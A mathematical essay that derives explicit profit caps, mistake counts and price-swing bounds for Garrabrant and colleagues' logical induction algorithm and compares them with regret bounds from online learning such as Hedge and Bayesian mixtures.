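This rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy, lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, and keeps every price between zero and one dollar. The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a price list that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost a full dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so none of its trades can make money in any world.

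A computer cannot always write such prices down exactly. Suppose a trader orders $1 - 2p^2$ shares of a sentence when its price is $p$. The order is zero at $p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.7071, which cannot be written as a fraction. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the order for day $n$ gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* describes this as a brute-force search through all the rational numbers. At 70 cents, the trader in the example buys 0.02 shares and gains at most 0.6 cents. This is within the limit through day 7, when the limit is about 0.78 cents, but not on day 8. A price of 70.7 cents stays within the limit through day 13.

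The allowances add up to less than a dollar. If $F_i$ is the combined trader's position from day $i$, then on every day $n$ and in every world $\mathbb{W}$,

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} F_i\Big) \le \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots + \frac1{2^n} < 1.$$

This holds even in worlds that the deductive process has already ruled out, because MarketMaker checks every assignment of true and false to the traded sentences.

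### Budgeter

A limit on the combined trader's gains does not by itself limit each member's gains, because one member could make a fortune while the others lost one. Budgeter holds each trader to a budget of $b$ dollars, where $b$ is a positive whole number. In a given world, the trader's remaining money is $b$ plus its net worth so far. If the order for day $n$ could lose more than that in some plausible world, Budgeter scales it down. It multiplies the order $T_n$ by the smallest value of

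$$\frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{b + \mathbb{W}\big(\sum_{i<n} T_i\big)}\right)}$$

over the worlds $\mathbb{W}$ plausible on day $n$. For example, a trader with 2 dollars left that orders ten shares at 50 cents could lose 5 dollars, so Budgeter reduces the order to four shares.

Budgeter also cancels all later orders once the original trader's net worth would have reached $-b$ or less in a world plausible at the time, so an order that needs scaling down is the trader's last. Suppose the earlier trader buys a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day, and the proof arrives on day 50. With a budget of one dollar, it buys two shares and never trades again, even after the proof shows it was right. With a budget of 25 dollars, it can keep buying forever, because it risks at most 24.50 dollars before the proof arrives.

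Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a budgeted trader's net worth never falls below $-b$ in any plausible world, and that Budgeter does not change a trader's trades if its net worth always stays above $-b$. Unlike MarketMaker's limit, the $-b$ limit applies only to plausible worlds. For example, a trader that keeps buying "1+1=2" after it has been proved loses without limit in a world where "1+1=2" is false.

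### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial $f$, and each pair defines a trader that runs the program for at most $f(n)$ steps on day $n$. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, the trader makes no trades that day. The list thus contains only polynomial-time traders and includes each of them at least once.

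Call the $k$th entry trader $k$. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for every budget $b$, keeps all the copies inactive before day $k$, and adds their orders with weights that shrink as $k$ and $b$ grow:

$$F_n = \sum_{k \ge 1}\ \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{k,b}_n,$$

where $B^{k,b}_n$ is the order on day $n$ from the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$. Only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$. Each has infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm can calculate an amount that none of the active traders could have lost so far. Copies with larger budgets all place the same order, so TradingFirm can combine them into one term and the sum becomes finite.

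### The bound

Take any trader $k$, any budget $b$, any day $n$ and any world $\mathbb{W}$ plausible on that day. The copy of trader $k'$ with budget $b'$ loses at most $b'$ dollars and has weight $2^{-k'-b'}$, so the total weighted loss of all the copies is at most

$$\sum_{k'\ge 1} 2^{-k'} \cdot \sum_{b'\ge 1} b'\,2^{-b'} = 1 \cdot 2 = 2.$$

The combined trader gains less than one dollar. If the chosen copy gained more than the others could lose plus that dollar, the combined trader would break its limit. Therefore

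$$2^{-k-b}\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} B^{k,b}_i\Big) - 2 \ \le\ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} F_i\Big) \ <\ 1,$$

and so

$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} B^{k,b}_i\Big) < 3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

With a budget of one dollar, the first trader on the list always gains less than 12 dollars, and the tenth less than 6,144.

The derivation uses Lemma 5.1.3 of the 2016 paper for MarketMaker, Lemma 5.2.2 for Budgeter, and a step in the proof of Lemma 5.3.3 for the losses of the other traders. Garrabrant and colleagues use these lemmas to prove that no polynomial-time trader exploits LIA, but they do not state the inequality as a rate, even in their section on convergence rates.

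The bound applies to the budgeted, delayed copy of a trader, which may differ from the original. A trader that spends exactly one dollar needs a budget of 2, because with a budget of 1, Budgeter cancels its orders if its net worth reaches minus one dollar. Its cap is then $12 \cdot 2^k$ dollars. The copy skips trades before day $k$, so the bound doesn't cover them, and skipping them can change the trader's risk. Suppose trader 10 buys a share on day 3 and sells it on day 20. Its delayed copy sells a share on day 20 that it never bought, so it could lose money on a trade that was safe for the original.

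### What the constant hides

The factor $2^k$ depends on the trader's position in the list. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits, so if the list is ordered by length, a 100-bit program may be near position $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Its weight is then about $2^{-2^{100}}$, not $2^{-100}$. The cap on its profit, in dollars, has about $4 \times 10^{29}$ digits, and the trader places no orders before about day $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

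Even on day $k$, trader $k$ has little influence on prices. The weights of its copies add up to $2^{-k}$, so an order for one share can gain the combined trader at most $2^{-k}$ dollars, which is also MarketMaker's allowance for that day. If no one else traded, MarketMaker could choose any price. Ten days later the allowance is 1,024 times smaller. If none of the copies has run out of money, MarketMaker must then set prices so that trader $k$'s order for one share gains at most about a tenth of a cent.

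The paper allows any computable list that contains every polynomial-time trader. Someone interested in one trader can put it first, which caps its profit at 12 dollars for a budget of one dollar, but this pushes the others down the list. A trader's numerical cap is therefore defined only for a specified list. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly call LIA's running time underspecified because it depends on how one lists the traders and the rational numbers.

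### Other weights and earlier starting days

The weights $2^{-k}$ are not essential. Give trader $k$ any positive weight $w_k$ that a computer can calculate, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and give its copy with budget $b$ the weight $w_k 2^{-b}$. The copies still lose at most 2 dollars between them, so the same argument gives the cap

$$\frac{3\cdot 2^b}{w_k}.$$

A natural choice of weight is $w = 2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program in bits, including its time limit. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Garrabrant and colleagues use weights of this kind elsewhere in the paper, where they show that if the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least a fixed multiple of $2^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

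The starting days can also change, because the derivation of the cap does not use them. The delay only ensures that finitely many traders are active each day, and starting each $\ell$-bit program on day $\ell$ also does this, with at most $2^n$ programs started by day $n$. But this earlier start greatly increases the number of traders to simulate, so finding prices takes more computation.

The table compares the two schemes for a budget of one dollar, assuming that a program of $\ell$ bits is at position $2^\ell$ in LIA's list.

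| Program length | Cap in LIA | Starting day in LIA | Cap with length weights | Starting day by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about $10^{309}$ dollars | 1,024 | 6,144 dollars | 10 |
| 20 bits | a number with about 316,000 digits | 1,048,576 | 6,291,456 dollars | 20 |
| 100 bits | a number with about $4 \times 10^{29}$ digits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars | 100 |

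The factor $2^b$ is also a matter of choice. Suppose the copy with budget $b$ has the weight

$$w \cdot \frac{2}{b(b+1)(b+2)}.$$

The weighted losses of all copies of one trader then add up to at most $w$ dollars, instead of $2w$, and the cap becomes $b(b+1)(b+2)/w$. For a budget of 25 dollars, the cap is $17{,}550/w$, compared with about $100{,}000{,}000/w$ under the original weights. The new weights give a lower cap for budgets of 8 dollars or more, but a higher one for budgets from 2 to 7 dollars.

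Reducing MarketMaker's allowances helps much less. They account for 1 of the 3 dollars in the original bound, and a designer could make that part as small as desired. The other 2 dollars come from the losses of other traders, so the factor of 3 could fall only to just above 2.

No choice of weights can give every trader a small cap on its profit. Ten of the coin-toss sentences that ruled out constant markets have 1,024 possible combined outcomes. In any logical inductor, at least one of these outcomes has a limiting price of at most 1/1,024 of a dollar. Each outcome can be given a trader that waits until the outcome's price is below 1/1,000 of a dollar and then spends one dollar on it. The orders can be gradual, because 1/1,024 is some way below 1/1,000. At least one trader gets 1,000 shares or more, so it is at least 999 dollars ahead in a plausible world where its outcome occurs.

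With $m$ tosses, a similar trader must be able to gain nearly $2^m$ dollars. A program needs roughly $m$ bits to specify one of the $2^m$ outcomes, plus a fixed number for the trading rule. So any caps that cover all traders must grow at least exponentially with program length. LIA's caps grow doubly exponentially because of its choice of weights.

### A criterion with capped profits

The bound suggests a stronger standard for markets than the logical induction criterion. Fix a list of all polynomial-time traders, with a weight $w_k$ and a starting day for each. A market meets the *capped-profit criterion* with constant $C$ if the following holds for every trader $k$, every budget $b$ and every day $n$. If the trader's net worth, counting only trades from its starting day onward, has stayed above $-b$ in every plausible world up to day $n$, then on day $n$ it is at most

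$$\frac{C\cdot 2^b}{w_k}$$

in every plausible world. LIA meets this criterion with $C = 3$, $w_k = 2^{-k}$ and starting day $k$.

Any market that meets the capped-profit criterion is a logical inductor. If a trader exploited the market, its net worth would be bounded below but not above. Omitting the trades it made before the starting day changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so the delayed trader would eventually exceed its cap.

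A market that fails the new criterion fails on a specific day. By day $n$ only finitely many traders have started, each is a program with a time limit, and only finitely many truth assignments to the traded sentences matter, so a computer can check whether the prices so far have broken any cap. A finite record of prices can therefore prove that a market has failed the new criterion, though not that it will meet it forever. No finite record can prove that a market has failed the original criterion.

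Finite perturbations can break the capped-profit criterion. Suppose a market meets it with $C = 3$, length weights and starting days set by length, and we then change its price for "1+1=3" to one dollar for the first $M$ days, as in the earlier example. A trader that sells one share a day risks nothing, and once the deductive process refutes the sentence on day 50, it has made a dollar on every share sold. If its program has 20 bits, its cap for a budget of one dollar is 6,291,456 dollars, and its profit exceeds that when $M$ is greater than 6,291,475. If the bad price lasts for $10^{100}$ days, the market fails the criterion as long as some program of at most 329 bits carries out this strategy.

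LIA's own weights make the criterion much weaker. If the seller's shortest program has 100 bits and is near position $2^{100}$ in the enumeration, its cap is far above $10^{100}$ dollars. The market could then price "1+1=3" at a dollar for $10^{100}$ days without the seller exceeding its cap.

A market altered by a finite perturbation is still a logical inductor, so each trader with limited losses still has a finite limit on its gains, but that limit may be higher. In the proof of closure under finite perturbations, the new trader includes a table of the old prices, which makes its program longer. If traders are weighted by program length, each extra bit halves the trader's weight and so doubles the limit on its gains. Theorems whose proofs rely on this closure result, such as the one about probabilities conditional on new axioms, would therefore need new constants.

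The 2016 paper suggests variations on its criterion, including faster or slower traders and different forms of order, but not a numerical cap on profit. One of its lemmas does limit the profits of a whole family of traders. It shows that no polynomial-time program can generate a sequence of traders in which each risks at most one dollar and, for every $k$, the $k$th can gain at least $k$ dollars in some plausible world. The proof combines the traders numbered $j2^j$, for $j = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, with weights $2^{-j}$. The combination would risk at most one dollar, but its $j$th term could contribute at least $j$ dollars, so it would exploit the market. The lemma applies to every logical inductor, but it gives no cap for any particular trader.

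In slides for a talk on the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues remark that Brouwer's theorem lets an algorithm meet "a fairly arbitrary set" of conditions against exploitation. LIA's profit cap is one such condition, with explicit numbers. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach to reasoners with limited computing power. They require an agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, with no deadline for any one test, and to follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. Since the lemmas about LIA lead almost directly to the capped-profit criterion, someone may already have suggested it in the online discussions of the theory.

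## From bounded profits to bounded errors

LIA's profit cap limits errors as soon as some trader earns a known amount from each one. A trader with weight $w$ and budget $b$ always gains less than $3\cdot 2^b/w$ dollars. If it gains at least $g$ dollars from every error of some kind, the number of those errors is less than

$$\frac{3\cdot 2^b}{w\,g}.$$

Proofs of the asymptotic theorems already supply suitable traders. The forum post *e roi lemma* describes the usual strategy for proving that logical inductors have some property, which is to assume that the property fails and then build a trader that earns unlimited money at bounded risk. Getting a number from the same argument takes four steps:

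1. Define the error, including its size.
2. Design a polynomial-time trader with continuous orders that profits from each error, and work out the smallest profit.
3. Find how far the trader's net worth can fall in any plausible world. The budget must be a whole number of dollars $b$ such that the net worth always stays strictly above $-b$.
4. Divide the profit cap by the smallest profit.

Each extra dollar of budget doubles the cap, so the budget should be as small as the third step allows.

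### Counting mistakes in provability induction

Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be theorems that a fast program can list. We count a mistake whenever the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is below 90 cents, which is an error of more than $\varepsilon = 0.1$. When this happens, a one-share trader buys a share of $\phi_n$ and waits for the proof before looking for another purchase. Suppose the trader's weight is $2^{-100}$. In LIA's own list, it is trader 100. If weights depend on program length, it is a 100-bit program, including the bits for the program that lists the theorems. In both cases, it starts trading on day 100.

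The trader never holds more than one unproved share, which cost less than 90 cents, and every earlier share has paid more than it cost. Its net worth therefore stays above minus 90 cents, and a budget of one dollar is enough. The cap is $6\cdot 2^{100}$ dollars, and each purchase gains more than 10 cents, so the number of purchases is less than

$$\frac{6\cdot 2^{100}}{0.1} \approx 7.6\cdot 10^{31}.$$

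This limit also covers shares in theorems that have not yet been proved. It holds in every plausible world, and if the axioms are consistent, one of those worlds makes all the theorems true. In that world, the trader profits on the day it buys. The trader waits for a proof before buying again only to protect its budget, since two unproved shares at 89 cents each would put 1.78 dollars at risk.

TradingFirm ignores orders from before day 100. That does no harm here, because the trader only buys, and skipping a purchase cannot increase its losses.

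The trader must also detect when a proof has arrived, but the deductive process may be too slow to simulate in full. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a test called "maybe open". On day $n$, the test treats a sentence as unsettled unless a computation of at most $n$ steps shows that the deductive process has settled it by day $n$. The trader may therefore notice a proof late but never early, so it stays within its budget.

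### The cost of gradual orders

To obey the continuity rule, the one-share trader can increase its purchase gradually from nothing at 91 cents to a whole share at 90 cents. At prices between the two, it may buy a fraction of a share, which uses up part of its one-share allowance. As in Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, it never buys more than the remaining allowance. For example, if it holds 0.3 unproved shares and the next price is 85 cents, it buys 0.7.

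To count mistakes with this trader, pick one, wait until the trader has confirmed the proofs of everything it bought up to that day, pick the next mistake after that, and so on. From the day after one chosen mistake up to and including the day of the next, the trader buys at least one share in total. Each share costs less than 91 cents and so gains more than 9 cents. The bound becomes

$$\frac{6\cdot 2^{100}}{0.09} \approx 8.5\cdot 10^{31},$$

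which is 11 per cent higher than before. If the purchase grew over the range from 95 cents to 90, the bound would double. A very narrow range costs almost nothing in profit, but the program needs more digits to specify it. With length weights, each extra bit doubles the cap, so the narrowest range does not give the best bound.

### Reinvesting the profits

Garrabrant and colleagues note in a footnote that they chose their traders for ease of proof, and that a clever trader could exploit low prices on theorems faster. The one-share trader is inefficient because it keeps buying single shares even when it has $10^{30}$ dollars.

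A reinvesting trader starts with its budget of one dollar and buys as many shares as it has dollars. Its first purchase is one share for less than 90 cents, and once the proof arrives it has more than 1.10 dollars. It then buys more than 1.1 shares and ends up with more than 1.21 dollars. After $N$ purchases its wealth exceeds $1.1^N$ dollars in the world where all the theorems are true. The cap keeps this wealth below $1 + 6\cdot 2^{100}$ dollars, so

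$$N < \frac{\ln(1 + 6\cdot 2^{100})}{\ln 1.1} \approx 746.05.$$

LIA therefore allows at most 746 such purchases.

The trader spends less than 90 per cent of its money each time, so its net worth stays above minus one dollar. If it spent everything, its net worth could reach exactly minus one dollar, and Budgeter would stop it. It can safely spend 99 per cent, which multiplies its wealth by at least 1.11 each time and lowers the limit to 681.

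A reinvesting trader's orders depend on when it started. If its program began on day 1 and had made 100 dollars by day 100, it would order 100 shares, but its copy in TradingFirm would have just started, with one dollar. The program therefore needs an instruction to begin with one dollar on its starting day or later. Gradual orders also raise the limit from 746 to 825, because when purchases grow as the price falls from 91 to 90 cents, each round is only guaranteed to multiply wealth by 1.09.

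The one-share trader and the reinvesting trader are different programs, so their weights may differ. With length weights, each extra bit in a program doubles the one-share bound but adds only about 7.3 to the reinvesting bound. If the reinvesting program has 120 bits instead of 100, its bound is 891.

The table gives bounds for programs of three lengths, excluding the cost of gradual orders. The last column relies on the earlier assumption that a program of $\ell$ bits is at position $2^\ell$ in LIA's own list.

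| Program length | One share, length weights | Reinvesting, length weights | Reinvesting, LIA's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 63 million | 164 | 7.6 million |
| 100 bits | $7.6\cdot 10^{31}$ | 746 | $9.2\cdot 10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 bits | $6.4\cdot 10^{302}$ | 7,291 | $7.8\cdot 10^{301}$ |

With length weights, reinvestment makes the number of mistakes roughly proportional to program length. With LIA's own list, the number is still exponential in program length, though far below the one-share bound for that list.

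The limit also depends on the size of the error. For a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and a weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit is about $71/\varepsilon$. At prices below 50 cents, a trader that stakes 99 per cent of its money on each purchase nearly doubles its money each time, so it can make at most 103 purchases, or about one per bit of its program.

Reinvestment also helps when a trader sometimes loses. Suppose half the sentences in a list are true, in a pattern no fast program can predict, and the market prices them all at 40 cents. A trader that buys one share at a time gains 10 cents per share on average, but it would lose 20 dollars on a run of 50 false sentences. To survive that run, it would need a budget of at least 21 dollars, which makes its cap about a million times higher. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof for such lists guarantees a profit only once the proportion of true sentences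 has settled, so it gives no explicit bound.

A trader that stakes one sixth of its wealth each time needs a budget of only one dollar. A true sentence multiplies its wealth by 1.25 and a false one by 5/6, so a pair with one of each multiplies it by 25/24. If each answer arrives before the next purchase, a trader of weight $2^{-100}$ can go through at most 1,741 such pairs. A run of false sentences reduces the trader's wealth and postpones its profits, but the trader never runs out of money.

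### Which mistakes the counts cover

If the trader can confirm each proof by the following day, it acts on every mistake from day 100 onward, so the bound limits the total number of mistakes. If proofs take longer, it ignores any mistakes made while it waits. Suppose the proof of $\phi_n$ arrives on day $2^n$ and the trader buys on day 100. It cannot buy again until day $2^{100}$, and LIA could price every theorem in between at zero without violating the bound.

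The counts also don't show when the purchases happen. All 746 could happen in the first few years, or the last could come after day $10^{100}$. The profit cap alone doesn't bound these dates, but adding a limit on the wait for proofs can.

These bounds hold for LIA, but other logical inductors can exceed them, because changing LIA's prices on finitely many days can add any finite number of mistakes. In the online discussion of the theory, a commenter, IAFF User 240, allows that a faster version of LIA with a good ordering of traders might perform well, but says this would be "for reasons above and beyond satisfying the LI criterion". The bounds here are consistent with this, since they depend on the traders' weights.

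### Underpricing after the proof

A trader that buys one share of a sentence $\phi$ every day after the deductive process has released it can't lose money, so a budget of one dollar covers it. Its orders don't depend on the price, so they are already continuous. On day $n$ it gains $1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ dollars. If $s$ is the first day on which the trader is active and has confirmed the proof, then

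$$\sum_{n \ge s} \big(1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi)\big) \le \frac{6}{w}.$$

With a weight of $2^{-100}$, the total underpricing is at most $7.6\cdot 10^{30}$ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trader to prove that a theorem's limiting price is 1, but their trader also waits until the price is close to its limit. This bound does not require that wait.

Because the trader takes no risk, it can place much larger orders. Suppose it buys $2^n$ shares on day $n$. It can write this number with $n+1$ binary digits, so it still runs in polynomial time. Its gain on day $n$ alone must be below the cap, which gives

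$$1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi) < 6\cdot 2^{100-n} \quad \text{for all } n \ge s.$$

From day 106 onward, the price is above 90 cents on every day after the trader has confirmed the proof. From day 120 onward, it is within $0.000006 of $1. In LIA's own list, a trader at position $k$ guarantees a price above 90 cents from day $k+6$ onward, once it has confirmed the proof.

This is a true convergence time, though it depends on when the proof arrives. A single program can cover every theorem that the deductive process releases. On day $n$ it buys $2^n$ shares of each sentence it can confirm among the first $n$ released, so the same weight and starting day apply to all of them. Before the proof arrives, a trader can't place such large orders, because the shares might be worthless in some plausible world.

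### Counting price swings

The proof that prices converge gives a limit on how often a price can swing across a band. For a band from 40 to 60 cents, the trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and holds a full share by 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It always holds between zero and one share.

For a band from $p - \varepsilon$ to $p + \varepsilon$, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the trader's cash on day $n$ is at least

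$$-p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{i \le n} |T_i[\phi]|,$$

where $|T_i[\phi]|$ is the number of shares it buys or sells on day $i$. Here $p = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so its net worth never falls below minus 50 cents, and a budget of one dollar is enough. For each swing from 40 cents or less to 60 cents or more, it buys one share and sells one, which brings in at least 10 cents. With a weight of $2^{-100}$, the number of upward swings is therefore less than $7.6\cdot 10^{31}$. If the trader could buy and sell whole shares at the edges of the band, it would gain 20 cents per swing, so gradual orders double this bound. Like the reinvesting trader, it must begin from scratch on its starting day or later.

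Reinvestment reduces the count here too. Let the trader set aside 10 cents of its dollar and stake the rest, buying gradually between 41 and 40 cents and selling gradually between 59 and 60. Each upward swing multiplies the staked money by at least 59/41, or about 1.44. After $N$ swings,

$$0.9\cdot\left(\tfrac{59}{41}\right)^N < 0.9 + 6\cdot 2^{100},$$

so $N$ is at most 195. This trader never needs a proof, because it sells its shares back to the market. The bound therefore also applies to sentences that the axioms leave open.

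Doob's upcrossing inequality is a similar result in probability theory, and its proof also relies on buying low and selling high. It applies to martingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value always equals the current value. The probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns to an event is a martingale under the reasoner's own beliefs, so the expected number of times it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 is at most $0.4/0.2 = 2$. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014) proves that Doob's inequality can be exactly tight. LIA's limit of 195 is much higher, but it is a worst-case limit for a particular sentence rather than an average.

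Results in this field often bound how many times something happens without bounding when it happens. *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026) considers nonnegative supermartingales, random sequences that stay at or above zero and never rise on average. It notes that a computable rate of convergence is generally impossible for them and gives a rate of *metastability* instead. Such a rate gives a time by which the sequence must have begun a stretch, of any chosen length, in which it changes very little, though it may fluctuate more again afterward.

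*A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024) gives a formula for turning a count of movements into such a date. Suppose a sequence makes at most $k$ separate movements of size $\varepsilon$, and let $\tilde g(n) = n + g(n)$. Then a calm stretch from some day $n$ to day $n + g(n)$ begins no later than the day found by applying $\tilde g$ to zero $k$ times. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) shows that a rate of this form is equivalent to a bound on the number of movements.

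The same reasoning applies to LIA. Five bands of 20 cents cover the prices from zero to one dollar, and any movement of 40 cents or more completely crosses at least one of them. Suppose each band has a reinvesting trader of weight at least $2^{-100}$, with the traders for the top two bands selling $\phi$ high and buying it back low. The middle band then has the highest limit, with at most 195 upward crossings and so at most 391 crossings in both directions. The five bands together therefore allow at most $5 \times 391 = 1{,}955$ movements of 40 cents or more.

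If we divide the days after the traders start into blocks of a million, at most 1,955 blocks can contain such a movement, so at least one of the first 1,956 does not. The price of $\phi$ therefore stays within a 40-cent range for a million days in a row at some point in roughly the first two billion days. The argument doesn't identify the block or rule out large movements later.

### A general conversion for other theorems

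Several proofs in the 2016 paper rely on a lemma about return on investment, which also gives explicit counts for LIA. The lemma starts with a sequence of traders, each of which eventually gains at least $\varepsilon$ dollars per share traded in every world consistent with the axioms. These traders can be thought of as employees of a trading firm, which is itself a polynomial-time trader. The firm scales down new investments so that its unsettled investments never involve more than one share in total.

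An investment stops counting against this allowance once at most a fraction $\varepsilon/3$ of its trading remains and its trades so far have a guaranteed profit of at least $2\varepsilon/3$ dollars per share. The remaining trades can lose at most $\varepsilon/3$ dollars per share, so the firm keeps a profit of at least $\varepsilon/3$ dollars per share. The firm's net worth never falls below minus one dollar.

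Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the size of the investments must tend to zero, without saying how quickly. For LIA, the profit cap supplies a number. The firm's net worth might reach exactly minus one dollar, so it needs a budget of 2, and with a weight of $2^{-100}$ its cap is $12\cdot 2^{100}$ dollars. Count only one-share investments that come after all the earlier counted ones, and everything before them, have settled. Their number is less than

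$$\frac{3\,(1 + 12\cdot 2^{100})}{\varepsilon}.$$

For provability induction with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $4.6\cdot 10^{32}$, or six times the bound from the one-share trader. The lemma gives a looser bound because it allows for investments that take many trades to complete.

The lemma also covers errors that no proof ever reveals. Suppose the price of every sentence $\phi_n$ in a list rises above 60 cents on some day after day $n$. By the preemptive learning theorem, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is then below 40 cents for only finitely many $n$. The employees in the theorem's proof buy $\phi_n$ while its price is low and sell it after the price rises. With gradual orders, each gains at least 10 cents from trading two shares, or 5 cents per share traded. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives a limit of about $9.1\cdot 10^{32}$ such errors, counting only those that come after the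 earlier investments have settled.

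## Comparison with regret bounds in online learning

A reinvesting trader's wealth grows exponentially, so LIA's limit of 746 purchases for such a trader depends on the logarithm of the trader's profit cap. The same logarithm appears in online learning, where researchers routinely prove bounds that hold after any finite number of rounds and have small explicit constants. LIA's profit cap gives bounds of the same form if each answer arrives before the next question.

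### Prediction with expert advice

The basic model of online learning is prediction with expert advice. In each round, a learner divides a total weight of 1 among $N$ experts. An adversary then reveals a loss between 0 and 1 for each expert, and the learner's loss is the weighted average of these losses. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) measures performance by regret against the best single expert. The adversary may choose the losses to maximize this regret.

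The Hedge algorithm trusts each expert in proportion to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate. After $T$ rounds its regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof follows the sum of the $N$ terms $e^{-\eta L}$. The sum starts at $N$. If the best expert's total loss is $L^*$, the sum at the end is at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, because that expert's own term is part of it. In a round where the learner's loss is $m$, the sum changes by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta m + \eta^2/8}$, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. If the learner's total loss is $\hat L$, then

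$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N\, e^{-\eta \hat L + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound. With a low learning rate, Hedge is slow to move its trust to good experts, and with a high one it overreacts to luck. The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, for which the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 186, or 0.019 a round. If the best expert loses 4,000 points, Hedge loses at most 4,186. Ten times as many experts would raise the bound only to 215.

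No learner can do much better against every adversary. If each loss is 0 or 1, decided by an independent fair coin toss, any learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $T/2$, while the best of $N$ experts loses about $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ less when $N$ is large.

This choice of $\eta$ requires the learner to know $T$ in advance. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) uses a learning rate that decreases over time and proves a regret bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ that holds for all $T$ at once. In the example, this bound is 263 instead of 186.

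### Infinitely many experts

LIA has infinitely many traders, so the closer comparison is with an infinite list of experts. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) gives each expert $i$ an initial weight $p_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and runs Hedge from those weights with $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$. The regret against expert $i$ is then at most

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{8} + \sqrt T\, \ln\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

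The constant now depends on the expert. For an expert with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the regret bound after 10,000 rounds is 6,944, or 0.69 per round, which is a weak guarantee when no loss exceeds 1. After a million rounds, the bound falls to 0.069 per round. A learning rate chosen for this expert would lower that to 0.0059, but it would suit experts with other weights less well.

No single regret rate holds for every expert on the list. At any horizon $T$, some experts have such small weights that the bound exceeds $T$, and better weights cannot always fix this. Suppose the list contains an expert for every finite sequence of zeros and ones, and the outcomes are fair coin tosses. Any learner's expected loss is half a point per round, but some expert on the list has predicted all $T$ tosses correctly, so the expected regret against that expert is $T/2$ for every $T$.

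Given an expert's weight and a tolerance for average regret, we can calculate how many rounds are enough. For a weight of $2^{-100}$ and an average regret of 0.01, about 48 million rounds suffice. No computable function bounds the convergence times of theorems in a logical inductor.

### Bounds that do not grow with time

For some ways of measuring loss, the regret bound stays constant as $T$ grows. A forecaster's *log loss* in a round is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened. Take a list of forecasters with prior weights $w_\nu$ that add up to 1, and let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that forecaster $\nu$ gives to a whole sequence of outcomes $x$. A Bayesian reasoner who starts from these weights gives $x$ the probability

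$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x) \ \ge\ w_\mu\, \mu(x)$$

for every forecaster $\mu$ on the list. Taking $-\ln$ of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. This holds for every sequence of every length. With 1,000 equally weighted forecasters the extra loss is at most 6.9, and for a weight of $2^{-100}$ it is at most 69.3.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) notes that Hedge's weights can be read as a Bayesian's posterior probabilities for the experts. It gives a bound of $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(1/w)$ on the regret against an expert with initial weight $w$, for any loss that is "$\eta$-exp-concave", which roughly means that the loss curves enough for an average of several forecasts to do better than a random choice among them. Squared error meets this condition with $\eta = 1/2$, according to *Efficient Tracking of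 Large Classes of Experts*, so the regret against 1,000 experts with equal initial weights never exceeds 13.8.

The log-loss bound also describes a betting market. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who use the Kelly criterion, a rule that sets stakes to maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth. The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. For example, if two equally rich traders put the chance of rain at 80 and 40 per cent, a contract that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents. If it rains, the first trader's share of their combined wealth rises from a half to two thirds, as it would under Bayes' rule.

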